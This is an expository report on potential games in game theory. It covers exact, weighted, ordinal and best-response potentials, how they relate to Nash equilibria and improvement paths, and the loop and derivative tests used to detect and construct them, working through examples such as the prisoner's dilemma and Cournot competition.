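# Potential games: when one function records every player's incentives

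## Games, unilateral changes and equilibrium

In a potential game, one function of everyone's choices, called the potential, records what each player gains or loses by changing only their own choice. The players may have quite different interests, and none of them needs to know about the potential, but any player who raises their own payoff by changing only their own choice also raises the potential. Drivers choosing routes through a road network can play a potential game, as can firms choosing how much to produce. The Ising model of magnetism in physics has the same mathematical form.

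A game is any situation in which what happens to each participant depends on everyone's choices. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) define a game by a set of players, a set of strategies for each player (they say "actions"), and each player's preferences over the possible outcomes. An outcome is a profile, which consists of one strategy for each player. A payoff function represents a player's preferences by assigning a number to every profile, with higher numbers for profiles the player likes better. Each player chooses once, without seeing the others' choices. In symbols, s is a profile, sᵢ is player i's strategy in it, s₋ᵢ is the strategies of everyone else, and uᵢ(s) is player i's payoff.

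The Stag Hunt is a small game that illustrates most of the vocabulary. Osborne (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, takes it from a sentence by Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. In the two-player version, each hunter either pursues the stag or leaves to catch a hare, which one person can do alone. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the hunter who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff to the hunter who chooses the column.

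| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

A unilateral change is a move between profiles in which exactly one player switches strategy. In the table, it is a move within a single row or column. From (Stag, Hare), the row hunter can switch to Hare and gain 1, or the column hunter can switch to Stag and also gain 1. A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against the others' current strategies. Here Stag is the best reply to Stag (a payoff of 2 against 1), and Hare is the best reply to Hare (1 against 0).

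A Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no player gains by a unilateral change. Put differently, everyone's strategy is a best reply to everyone else's:

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ′.

The Stag Hunt has two such profiles, (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare).

As Osborne and Rubinstein point out, this condition does not describe how players arrive at an equilibrium or account for what a group might achieve by changing together. Both hunters would be better off moving from (Hare, Hare) to (Stag, Stag), where each gets 2 instead of 1. This move is a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. But it is a diagonal step in the payoff table, which requires both hunters to change their choices. Whichever hunter switches first drops from 1 to 0, so (Hare, Hare) can persist although both would prefer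 (Stag, Stag).

An equilibrium is also not always a good guide to what people do. In the traveller's dilemma, two people each name a whole number of dollars between 180 and 300. Both receive the lower of the two numbers, and if the numbers differ, the person who named the higher one pays $5 to the other. If both name the same number above 180, either can gain $4 by going one dollar lower, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 180. Of the roughly 21,000 game theory students who have answered the question on Rubinstein's website, 22% chose 180 and 43% chose 300. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest that many people dislike making a few dollars at someone else's expense. If so, the payoffs in the game are wrong, and the result is weaker evidence against the idea of equilibrium than it first seems.

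Players can also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's strategies, and a pure strategy is the special case that puts all the probability on one of them. Players who face mixed strategies compare expected payoffs. The Stag Hunt has a third equilibrium, in which each hunter chooses Stag with probability one half. Stag then yields 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 1. Hare always yields 1, so neither hunter can do better by changing. An equilibrium is pure if nobody randomises and mixed if some players may randomise. One can also interpret the probabilities as shares of a large population in which half the hunters always choose Stag and the other half always choose Hare.

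For pure equilibria, only the order of each player's payoffs matters. Osborne notes that payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 give the same ranking of three profiles as payoffs of 100, 0 and −2. With mixed strategies, players weigh probabilities of different outcomes, so the sizes of the gaps between payoffs matter too. These sizes also matter when comparing a player's gain with the change in a common function, which is why potentials come in stricter and looser forms.

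### Matching pennies

Some games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, the second player pays the first a dollar. If they differ, the first pays the second a dollar.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In every cell, one player can gain by switching. Suppose the players start at (Heads, Heads) and take turns to improve. The second player switches to Tails. The first player is now losing, so switches to Tails as well. The second player then switches back to Heads, and the first player follows, which returns them to (Heads, Heads). Each of the four switches raised the mover's payoff by 2, and the players can repeat this cycle forever.

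The game has a mixed equilibrium. If the first player showed heads more than half the time, the second would do best by always showing tails. The first would then do best by always showing tails too, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out showing heads less than half the time. Both players must therefore show heads half the time, and each expects to break even.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that this always works: every finite game, meaning one with finitely many players and strategies, has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise. A second proof, which Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, preferred to the first, runs as follows. Take any profile of mixed strategies. For each player and each pure strategy, work out how much the player would gain by switching to it, and write zero if the switch would not pay. Then move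 the player's probabilities towards the strategies with positive gains:

new probability of a strategy = (old probability + gain from that strategy) ÷ (1 + sum of all the player's gains).

This rule maps profiles to profiles continuously, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result of topology, implies that it leaves at least one profile unchanged. All the gains at that profile must be zero, because every mixed strategy puts some weight on a pure strategy that does no better than the mixture as a whole. That pure strategy has zero gain, so its probability would shrink if any of the same player's other gains were positive. The profile is therefore an equilibrium.

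Nash's theorem leaves open whether a game has a pure equilibrium and whether players would ever reach the equilibrium it guarantees. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) observe in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that the adjustment rule in Nash's proof fails to converge to an equilibrium, and show that this failure is one case of a much wider impossibility.

*The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics* reviews two earlier results on games with random payoffs. If one draws all the payoffs of a two-player game independently from a continuous distribution, the chance that the game has a pure equilibrium approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as the number of strategies grows. For zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, the chance goes to zero. So pure equilibria are fairly common, but one can't count on a game having one without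 knowing something about its structure.

### One function for everyone

A single function of the profile would settle both points if it increased whenever a player gained by a unilateral change. In a finite game, the function would be highest at some profile. No player could gain by a unilateral change from that profile, so it would be a pure equilibrium. Players who improved in turn could never return to an earlier profile, because each change would increase the function. The remaining question is which games have such a function.

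The simplest case is a game in which the players share a goal. Suppose two friends want to meet at a stadium and do not mind at which gate. Each gets 1 if they choose the same gate and 0 if they do not, so their common payoff is already a function that records both players' incentives. More surprisingly, players' incentives to deviate may be as though they had a common payoff function even when there is considerable conflict between them, as Yildiz (2024) notes in the lecture slides *Potential Games*.

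The prisoner's dilemma is one of Yildiz's examples. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, and with the payoffs that Osborne and Rubinstein use, the table looks like this:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 6, 6 | 0, 7 |
| **Defect** | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player exactly 1 more than cooperating, whether the other player cooperates (7 instead of 6) or defects (1 instead of 0). So when one player switches in either direction, that player's payoff changes by the same amount as the number of defectors. This single number therefore records both players' incentives. They act as if they both wanted to maximize defection, though neither does. The number is highest when both defect, which is the only profile that both would trade for mutual cooperation.

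Matching pennies has no such function, because the function would have to rise at each of the four switches in the cycle and still return to its starting value.

### Where the idea came from

Robert Rosenthal built the first general example in 1973. In the games he studied, now called congestion games, players choose sets of resources, such as the roads that make up a route, and the cost of each resource depends only on how many players use it. Rosenthal wrote down one function that records every player's incentives in any such game, which showed that all congestion games have pure equilibria.

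Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley later defined potentials for games of any kind, in a paper they first circulated in 1988 and published in 1996. They introduced the subject with Cournot competition, an example from economics in which firms choose how much of a good to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

A version with two firms shows what puzzled them. Let the firms produce q₁ and q₂, let the price be 1 − q₁ − q₂, and let each unit cost c to make. The first firm's profit is q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂ − c), and the second's is the same with q₂ in front. Now consider the product

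q₁ × q₂ × (1 − q₁ − q₂ − c).

This product is the first firm's profit multiplied by q₂, which the first firm cannot change. As long as q₂ is positive, any change in its own output that raises the first firm's profit also raises the product, and the same holds for the second firm. The three factors add up to 1 − c, and the product of three positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. So the product is largest when each firm produces (1 − c)/3, which is also the Nash equilibrium.

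The firms therefore behave as if they were working together to maximise this product, though it is hard to see why anybody would want to. The product differs from their joint profit, which would be highest at a total output of (1 − c)/2, a level they exceed by a third in equilibrium. Monderer and Shapley asked what the firms were jointly trying to maximise, and wrote that they had no answer.

Margaret Slade worked on much the same puzzle in a 1989 working paper that became a journal article, *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?* (Slade 1994). A monopolist maximises profit, and a competitive industry behaves as if somebody were maximising social welfare. Slade asked whether a handful of competing firms also act as if they were maximising some "fictitious" objective. She derived conditions under which an outside observer could not tell the firms' equilibrium from the solution of a single optimisation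 problem. She also found that equilibria that are not maxima of the fictitious function are unstable, apart from exceptional cases.

Sign conventions differ across the literature. Economists usually give players payoffs to maximise, while work on traffic gives them costs to minimise, and physicists describe systems that settle towards low energy. In this report, "potential" always means a function that goes up when the player who moves gains. A cost is a payoff with a minus sign in front, so a function that tracks costs or energies becomes a potential when its sign is reversed.

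## What a potential function is, and its weaker forms

An exact potential is a function P of the profile whose change equals the mover's payoff change at every unilateral change. In symbols, for every player i, every combination s₋ᵢ of the others' strategies, and any two strategies sᵢ and sᵢ′ of player i,

uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) = P(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) − P(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

The left side has a separate payoff function for each player, while the right side has the same P for all of them.

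Monderer and Shapley illustrated the definition in their 1996 paper with a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the two players' payoffs, with the potential in brackets.

| | Defect | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Defect** | 1, 1 (P = 4) | 9, 0 (P = 3) |
| **Cooperate** | 0, 9 (P = 3) | 6, 6 (P = 0) |

There are four unilateral changes to check. (Reversing a change only flips the sign on both sides of the equation.)

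| Unilateral change | Mover's payoff | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Row player defects against a cooperator | 6 → 9 | 0 → 3 |
| Column player defects against a cooperator | 6 → 9 | 0 → 3 |
| Row player defects against a defector | 0 → 1 | 3 → 4 |
| Column player defects against a defector | 0 → 1 | 3 → 4 |

The number of defectors was a potential for the earlier version of the dilemma, but it is not an exact potential here, because it goes up by 1 each time a player switches to defecting, while that player's gain is 3 in one case and 1 in the other.

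### The part of the payoff that others control

In this game, the row player's payoff minus the potential is −3 in both cells where the column player defects (1 − 4 and 0 − 3) and 6 in both cells where the column player cooperates (9 − 3 and 6 − 0), so the difference depends only on the column player's choice.

The same is true of every game with an exact potential. Norde and Tijs (1996), in *Determinateness of Strategic Games with a Potential*, give a short proof of this result, which they credit to Facchini, van Megen, Borm and Tijs. A function P is an exact potential if and only if every player's payoff has the form

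uᵢ(s) = P(s) + dᵢ(s₋ᵢ).

If each payoff has the form uᵢ = P + dᵢ, where dᵢ depends only on the other players' strategies, then dᵢ stays the same when player i switches strategy, so uᵢ and P change by the same amount. Conversely, suppose P is an exact potential and define dᵢ as uᵢ − P. When player i switches, uᵢ and P change by the same amount, so dᵢ stays the same and therefore depends only on the other players' strategies.

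Every exact potential game is therefore the sum of two simple games. In one, every player receives P, and in the other, no player can affect their own payoff. The term dᵢ is an externality, an effect of the other players' choices that player i can't change. In the dilemma, a player who defects lowers the other's externality term from 6 to −3. P leaves out this loss of 9, so it can be highest at an outcome that is bad for both players.

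An exact potential is also unique up to a constant. Suppose P and R are both exact potentials for the same game. When one player changes strategy, P and R both change by the change in that player's payoff, so P − R stays the same. We can get from any profile to any other by switching the players one at a time, so P − R has the same value everywhere. We could add 100 to every value of P in the dilemma, but we couldn't alter the differences between them. The difference in potential between two profiles is therefore well defined even if several players choose differently in them.

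### Weaker forms

Exact equality is a strong condition, and many arguments work with a weaker one. In the table below, Δuᵢ and ΔP are the changes in player i's payoff and in P when player i switches strategy.

| Form of potential | Condition at every unilateral change |
|---|---|
| Exact | Δuᵢ = ΔP |
| Weighted | Δuᵢ = wᵢ × ΔP, where wᵢ is a fixed positive number for each player |
| Ordinal | Δuᵢ > 0 if and only if ΔP > 0 |
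| Generalised ordinal | if Δuᵢ > 0, then ΔP > 0 |

Each form implies all those below it. An exact potential is a weighted potential whose weights are all 1, and multiplying by a positive weight never changes a sign. None of the implications can be reversed.

Weighted potentials arise when players measure their payoffs in different units. If we write the column player's payoffs in the 1996 dilemma in cents and leave the row player's in dollars, P becomes a weighted potential with weights 1 and 100. The game no longer has an exact potential, because between mutual cooperation and mutual defection that function would have to rise by 3 + 100 = 103 if the row player switched first, and by 300 + 1 = 301 if the column player did. Each player's payoff still splits into two parts, uᵢ = wᵢP + dᵢ(s₋ᵢ). *Best Response Equivalence* (Morris and Ui, 2003) describes weighted potential games as games with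 a common payoff function, up to a positive multiple for each player and a term that depends only on the other players' strategies.

For a game with only an ordinal potential, Yildiz takes a prisoner's dilemma and changes one number.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 0 | 1, 2 |

The number of defectors still goes up exactly when the mover gains, so it is an ordinal potential. An exact potential would have to rise from mutual cooperation to mutual defection by 1 + 2 = 3 if the row player switched first and by 1 + 1 = 2 if the column player did, so none exists. No weighted potential exists either, because whatever the weights, the row player contributes the same amount to both totals while the column player contributes twice as much to the first as to the second.

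Cournot competition is a more useful example. Let n firms produce q₁, …, qₙ, let Q be their total output, and let the price F(Q) depend on that total in any way at all. If each unit costs every firm c to make, firm i's profit is qᵢ(F(Q) − c). Now take

P = q₁ × q₂ × ⋯ × qₙ × (F(Q) − c).

As in the two-firm case, this is firm i's profit multiplied by the outputs of the other firms, so P is an ordinal potential when all outputs are positive. It is not a weighted potential, because the multiplier varies with what the other firms produce.

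An exact potential for this game requires more of the demand curve. Yildiz shows that one exists only if demand is linear, F(Q) = a − bQ, in which case it is

a Σ qᵢ − b Σ qᵢ² − b Σ qᵢqⱼ − Σ cᵢ(qᵢ),

where the third sum runs over all pairs of firms. In this version each firm can have its own cost function cᵢ. The ordinal potential allows any demand curve, but the firms must share the same constant unit cost, since otherwise they would have no common factor F(Q) − c.

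Generalised ordinal potentials differ from ordinal ones only in how they treat a switch that leaves the mover's payoff unchanged. An ordinal potential must stay the same at such a switch, and sometimes that is impossible:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

Starting from (Top, Left), the row player gains by switching to Bottom, the column player then gains by switching to Right, and the row player then gains by returning to Top. An ordinal potential would have to rise at each step. It would also have to be equal at (Top, Left) and (Top, Right), because the column player is indifferent between them, so no ordinal potential exists. A generalised ordinal potential can take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 along the path, because it can differ between outcomes even when the column player is indifferent between them.

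A further form looks only at each player's best strategies. P is a best-response potential if, whatever the others do, the strategies that maximise P are the same as those that maximise the player's own payoff:

argmax uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) = argmax P(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ), with both maxima taken over sᵢ.

Mark Voorneveld introduced the best-response potential in 2000. Every ordinal potential is a best-response potential, since it ranks a player's strategies in the same order as the payoff does. But a best-response potential can exist in a game that has none of the other kinds of potential. Suppose each player in matching pennies can also walk away with $2 for certain, and that showing a coin pays nothing if the other player has walked away. Walking away is then always the best reply, and the number of players who walk away is a best-response potential. The endless cycle among heads and tails remains, so the game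 has no generalised ordinal potential. *Ordinal Games* extends the definition to players whose preferences no numerical payoff can represent. In that setting, a game has a best-response potential if and only if it has no cycle of best replies.

### What a potential implies for pure equilibria

With an ordinal potential P, when one player changes strategy, that player's payoff rises if and only if P rises. The game therefore has the same pure equilibria as a game in which every player receives P. The same holds for exact and weighted potentials, because they are also ordinal, and for best-response potentials, because an equilibrium is a profile of mutual best responses.

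*Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games* (Voorneveld, 1996) shows that if P is a generalised ordinal potential, any equilibrium of the game in which everyone receives P is an equilibrium of the original game. The converse can fail, and the paper's counterexample is a game in which every payoff is zero. Every profile of that game is an equilibrium and any function is a generalised ordinal potential, but most functions have few profiles where no player can raise the function's value by deviating alone.

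As before, a finite game has a pure equilibrium wherever P is highest, and this holds for every form of potential. (With a generalised ordinal potential or any stronger form, improvement also has to stop after finitely many steps, which is called the finite improvement property.)

An equilibrium only has to be a local peak of P, where P is at least as high as at every profile one player can reach by switching alone. It does not have to maximise P overall. If the stag in the Stag Hunt is worth 3 to each hunter instead of 2, the exact potential is 2 at (Stag, Stag), 1 at (Hare, Hare) and 0 at the two profiles where the hunters choose differently. (Hare, Hare) is an equilibrium because either hunter would lower P from 1 to 0 by switching, even though P is higher at (Stag, Stag).

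This comparison between the two equilibria depends on the potential being exact. An ordinal potential for the same game only needs to be higher at the two equilibria than at the other two profiles. It could be 2 at (Stag, Stag) and 5 at (Hare, Hare), which reverses the ranking. An ordinal potential is therefore not enough to justify predicting that players will end up at the potential maximiser.

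### Mixed strategies

Exact potentials carry over to games in which players randomise, where the potential of a mixed profile is the expected value of P. When player i switches from one pure strategy to another, the change in i's payoff equals the change in P for every combination of strategies the others might play. The two changes therefore remain equal when averaged over those combinations and over player i's own strategies. The same holds for weighted potentials, because the weight wᵢ multiplies the whole average. Monderer and Shapley proved the result, and *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) extends it to games in which constraints rule out some profiles.

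An ordinal potential may not carry over, as Aner Sela showed with a counterexample. Knowing only the signs of the payoff changes is not enough, because their average can be negative even if most of them are positive. The following small game gives an example, with an ordinal potential again in brackets.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 4 (P = 4) | 1, 1 (P = 3) | 0, 0 (P = 0) |
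| **Bottom** | 0, 0 (P = 1) | 0, 1 (P = 2) | 3, 0 (P = 1) |

Now let the column player also toss a coin between Left and Right, and suppose the row player starts at Top.

- The row player expects ½ from Top and 1½ from Bottom, so switches to Bottom.
- The column player gets 0 from the coin toss and 1 from Centre, so switches to Centre.
- The row player gets 0 from Bottom and 1 from Top, so switches back to Top.
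- The column player gets 1 from Centre and expects 2 from the coin toss, so switches back to the coin toss.

Each step benefits the player who makes it, yet the four steps bring the players back to where they started. No function can rise at every step and return to its starting value, so the game with mixed strategies does not have even a generalised ordinal potential. It still has an equilibrium at (Top, Left), where the original potential is highest.

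For mixed equilibria, it is enough that a game and its potential have the same best replies, provided this also holds when players are uncertain about what the others will do. Morris and Ui therefore define best-response potentials more strictly than Voorneveld did, requiring P and the player's own payoff to lead to the same best replies for every belief about the others' choices, including beliefs that spread probability over several possibilities. In their two-player example, the table shows a player's payoff from choosing the row when the opponent chooses the column, and x and y are positive numbers.

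| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | x | −x | −2x |
| **2** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | −2y | −y | y |

If x = y = 1, the game has an exact potential: 1 when the players choose the same number, 0 when their numbers are one apart, and −2 when they choose 1 and 3. Changing x changes how much a player can gain or lose by choosing 1, but not which beliefs make 1 better than the safe choice of 2. The same is true of y and 3. No belief makes both 1 and 3 at least as good as 2, because choosing 1 would require the opponent to be at least twice as likely to play 1 as 3, and choosing 3 would require the reverse. So the best replies are the same for all positive x and y, and the potential for x = y = 1 identifies them, although the game has no exact or weighted potential when x and y differ.

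Morris and Ui also sort earlier results by how much of the potential they use. Proofs that a pure equilibrium exists use only the order of payoffs, and results about equilibria in general use only best replies. Some models of noisy choice, in which the probability of a mistake depends on how much payoff the player loses by making it, use the sizes of the payoff changes and require the same weight for every player.

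### Infinite strategy sets

If players have infinitely many strategies, P may not have a highest value, and the game may have no equilibrium. This can happen even with one player, for whom the payoff function is itself a potential. Voorneveld gives the example of a player who names any whole number and receives that number, so a larger number is always better. If the player instead names a positive number x and receives −1/x, there is still no best choice, but the payoff stays below zero and a large enough x brings it as close to zero as the player likes.

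An approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, is a profile from which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by a unilateral change. Norde and Tijs prove that a game has one for every positive ε if it has an exact potential P that is bounded above. They choose a profile at which P is within ε of its least upper bound. No unilateral change can then raise P, or the mover's payoff, by more than ε. The argument requires an exact potential because a small rise in an ordinal potential could accompany a large gain for the mover.

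If P has no upper bound, the potential alone may not determine whether the players can all be satisfied, either by a high enough payoff or by having little to gain from switching strategies. Norde and Tijs compare two games in which two players name whole numbers i and j. In the first, both receive i + j. In the second, the player who names i receives i − j and the other receives j − i, so their interests are directly opposed. Both games have the exact potential i + j, and neither has an approximate equilibrium, because each player can always gain without limit by naming a higher number. But both players can reach any payoff they like in the first game by naming large numbers, while at least one player in the second always receives zero or less.

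If only one player has infinitely many strategies, however, Voorneveld shows that a generalised ordinal potential is enough to guarantee a weaker kind of approximate equilibrium. For any ε > 0 and any payoff level k, there is a profile at which each player either cannot gain more than ε by switching strategy or already receives at least k. A true pure equilibrium exists if that one player's strategy set is also compact (for a range of numbers, bounded and including its endpoints) and their payoff is upper semicontinuous in their own strategy. Upper semicontinuity means that if a sequence of strategies approaches a limit and their payoffs approach some value, the payoff at the limit is at least that value.

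When all players have compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs, an exact potential P is continuous. This is because players can move from a fixed profile to any other by switching one at a time, and the total change in P is the sum of the switching players' payoff changes, each of which is continuous. P therefore has a maximum, and any profile that attains it is a pure equilibrium.

Ordinal potentials need not inherit this continuity. Voorneveld constructs a two-player game in which each player chooses a number between 0 and 1, with payoffs

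u₁ = xy⁶/(x² + y²)³ and u₂ = x⁶y/(x² + y²)³,

both set to zero at x = y = 0. The payoffs are continuous, and P = xy/(x² + y²)³, also set to zero at that point, is an ordinal potential. But P grows without limit as x and y approach zero together, and Voorneveld proves that no other ordinal potential for this game has a maximum either. The game nevertheless has an equilibrium at (0, 0), where neither player can get more than zero by moving alone. Yildiz states more generally that an ordinal potential game with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs has a pure equilibrium, which Voorneveld's example shows one cannot always find by maximising P.

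Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean (2014) prove that if a potential is upper semicontinuous, its maximisers include a pure equilibrium that is trembling-hand perfect. Roughly, this means the equilibrium is a limit of equilibria in which every player has a small chance of choosing a strategy by mistake.

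## How to test for a potential and build one

A game has an exact potential if and only if the movers' payoff changes add up to zero along every closed path, which is a series of unilateral changes that starts and ends at the same profile. Monderer and Shapley proved this in their 1996 paper.

One half of the proof follows from the definition of an exact potential P. At each step of a path, the payoff change for the player who moves equals the change in P, so these payoff changes sum to zero on any path that returns to its starting point.

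For the other half, suppose that every closed path has a sum of zero. We choose a starting profile, set P to 0 there, and define P at any other profile as the sum of the movers' payoff changes along a path from the start to that profile. Any such path gives the same value, because if two paths had different sums, going out along one and back along the other would give a closed path with a nonzero sum. P is an exact potential because, when one player switches strategy, we can extend the path by that step, which changes P by exactly the mover's payoff change.

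### Loops of four profiles

Even a small game has many closed paths, but Monderer and Shapley showed that it is enough to check the four-profile loops in which player i switches strategy, player j switches, i switches back, and j switches back.

To see why, suppose all these loops sum to zero, and take any closed path. If two consecutive steps belong to different players, we can swap them. Both orders start at the same profile and end at the same profile, and together they form a four-profile loop, so the swap doesn't change the path's sum. Repeated swaps let us rearrange the path so that player 1 makes all their moves first, then player 2, and so on. Since the path ends where it began, player 1's moves lead back to their original strategy while nobody else moves, so player 1's payoff changes add up to zero. The same applies to each of the other players in turn, so the whole path sums to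 zero.

The test is easy to run on games in which two players each choose +1 or −1, which physicists call a spin. In the first game below, both players receive the product of their choices, u₁ = u₂ = s₁s₂. In the second, player 1 receives three times the product, so u₁ = 3s₁s₂ and u₂ = s₁s₂.

| Step | Mover | Payoff change if u₁ = u₂ = s₁s₂ | Payoff change if u₁ = 3s₁s₂, u₂ = s₁s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
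| (+1, +1) → (−1, +1) | Player 1 | −2 | −6 |
| (−1, +1) → (−1, −1) | Player 2 | +2 | +2 |
| (−1, −1) → (+1, −1) | Player 1 | −2 | −6 |
| (+1, −1) → (+1, +1) | Player 2 | +2 | +2 |
| **Sum** | | **0** | **−8** |

A 2×2 game has only one four-profile loop, apart from the choice of direction and starting point. The first game therefore has an exact potential, s₁s₂, and the second has none. (Going round the loop the other way gives +8.)

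The second game does have a weighted potential, again s₁s₂, with weights of 3 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. You test for a weighted potential by dividing each payoff change by the mover's weight before adding. If the weights are unknown, you can work out their required ratio from the loop. Here player 1's changes add up to −12 and player 2's to +4, so they cancel after division only if player 1's weight is three times player 2's. In a larger game, the same set of weights has to work for every loop.

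Matching pennies also gives a sum of size 8, but all four changes have the same sign, so no positive weights can make them cancel. You therefore can't tell from the size of the sum whether a game has a weighted potential.

### Filling in the values

The proof also shows how to build P, and *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games* (Sandholm, 2009) turns this method into an algorithm. The algorithm gives one profile an arbitrary value, such as 0, and connects every other profile to it by a tree of unilateral changes, so that exactly one route leads to each profile. Moving outward along the tree, it computes each profile's value by adding the mover's payoff change to the previous profile's value. Finally, it checks that the mover's payoff change equals the change in P for every unilateral change not in the tree.

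For u₁ = u₂ = s₁s₂, the first three steps in the table give P the values 0, −2, 0 and −2. The last step raises both P and player 2's payoff by 2, so P is an exact potential, equal to s₁s₂ − 1. For u₁ = 3s₁s₂ and u₂ = s₁s₂, the values are 0, −6, −4 and −10. The last step would raise P by 10, but player 2 gains only 2, so no exact potential exists. The discrepancy of 8 is the size of the sum round the loop.

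If a player has strategies A, B and C, the payoff change from A to C is the sum of the changes from A to B and from B to C, so we only need to check switches between neighbouring strategies. A 3×3 game has 12 of these. We used 8 of them, the ones in the tree, to build the potential, so 4 equations are left to check.

Szabó and Borsos (2015), in *Evolutionary potential games on lattices*, reach the same number using Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits. In a 3×3 game, the 9 profiles and the 18 possible switches between them form a network with 10 independent loops. Six of these lie within a single row or column, where only one player moves and the sum is always zero. The other four each pass through four profiles.

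Hino (2011) proved that we only need to check the four-profile loops made up of neighbouring strategies. In a payoff table, any other four-profile loop is the outline of a larger rectangle, which we can divide into small squares. When we add up the loops around these squares, each inner edge appears twice, in opposite directions, and cancels, leaving only the outline. For two players with ten strategies each, this reduces the number of loops from 2,025 to 81.

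With three players who have ten strategies each, Hino's test reduces the number of loops from 60,750 to 2,430, while the tree method leaves 1,701 equations. Hino's test has more to check because some of its loops are redundant when there are more than two players. If each of three players has two strategies, the eight profiles are the corners of a cube, and if the sums around five faces are zero, so is the sum around the sixth. But the tree method has to store a value of P for every profile, while Hino's test can check one loop at a time.

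Sandholm also devised a test that uses averages. In a two-player game, the test takes each entry in each player's payoff table, subtracts the average of its row and the average of its column, and adds the average of the whole table. This removes anything that depends on only one player's choice. In an exact potential game, each player's payoff differs from P only by a term that depends on the other player's choice, so both tables must reduce to the same table. Sandholm also proves that if the reduced tables match, the game has an exact potential.

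In the 1996 prisoner's dilemma, for example, both tables reduce to −½ where the players make the same choice and ½ where they choose differently. To recover the potential, add two further terms to this common table:

- for each row, the row player's average payoff in it minus their average over the whole table
- for each column, the column player's average payoff in it minus their average over the whole table

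This gives 1.5 when both defect, 0.5 when one does, and −2.5 when neither does. Each value is 2.5 less than its counterpart in the previous section (4, 3 and 0). With more than two players, one has to compare the tables for every pair of players and every combination of the others' strategies. Sandholm, who knew Hino's result before its publication, considered Hino's test better in practice because it needs less storage and preparation.

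### Smooth games

Suppose each player chooses a number from an interval, and the payoffs have continuous second derivatives. The four-profile test then becomes a condition on derivatives. An exact potential exists if and only if

∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = ∂²uⱼ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ for every pair of players i and j, at every profile.

Each side is a cross derivative, which measures how one player's choice affects the other's gain from choosing a slightly higher number. The condition comes from tiny loops in which player i raises xᵢ by h, player j raises xⱼ by k, and then i and j undo their changes in that order. Player i moves up while xⱼ is low and down while it is high, so i's two payoff changes add up to roughly −hk × ∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. Player j moves up while xᵢ is high and down while it is low, so j's changes add up to roughly +hk × ∂²uⱼ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. These two sums cancel on every such loop only if the cross derivatives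 are equal. As in Hino's argument, larger loops are made up of small ones.

For a weighted potential, the cross derivatives have to be equal after we divide each player's by that player's weight.

To build P in a smooth game, we replace the sum along a path by an integral. Let z(t) be any smooth path from a fixed profile z(0) to the profile x = z(1). Then

P(x) = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ (∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ)(z(t)) × zᵢ′(t) dt.

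The integral adds up what each player gains from their own movement along the path. When the cross derivatives are equal, every path between the same two points gives the same total.

In the previous section's oligopoly with linear demand, firm i's profit and marginal profit are

uᵢ = qᵢ(a − bQ) − cᵢ(qᵢ) and ∂uᵢ/∂qᵢ = a − bQ − bqᵢ − cᵢ′(qᵢ).

The derivative of marginal profit with respect to another firm's output is −b. This is the same for every pair of firms, so the game has an exact potential however many firms there are and whatever their cost functions. (Monderer and Shapley's 1996 text prints the cross derivative as a, a slip that does not affect the conclusion, since the derivatives only have to be equal.)

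We can build the potential by raising all outputs in proportion from zero, so that z(t) = tq. The integral is then

a Σ qᵢ − ½bQ² − ½b Σ qᵢ² − Σ cᵢ(qᵢ),

apart from a constant. Since Q² is the sum of the squared outputs plus twice the sum of qᵢqⱼ over all pairs of firms, this is the potential that Yildiz gives.

The same test explains why Yildiz found that demand must be linear. For a general demand curve F(Q), firm i's cross derivative is F′(Q) + qᵢF″(Q). Two firms with different outputs have the same cross derivative only if F″(Q) = 0, which must hold at every level of total output.

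### Tests for ordinal potentials

Sums of payoff changes can't test for the ordinal forms, because only the direction of each change matters. An improvement path is a sequence of unilateral strategy changes, each of which raises the mover's payoff. Monderer and Shapley proved that a finite game has a generalised ordinal potential if and only if every improvement path ends, which is called the finite improvement property.

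A generalised ordinal potential rises at every step of an improvement path, so in a finite game the path has to end.

Conversely, suppose every improvement path ends. Then no improvement path can return to an earlier profile, because otherwise the players could repeat the cycle forever. For each profile s, let P(s) be the number of profiles from which an improvement path leads to s. If some player gains by moving from s to t, every profile that leads to s also leads to t. The profile s also leads to t, but it is not counted in P(s) because no improvement path returns to it. P(t) is therefore larger than P(s), so P is a generalised ordinal potential.

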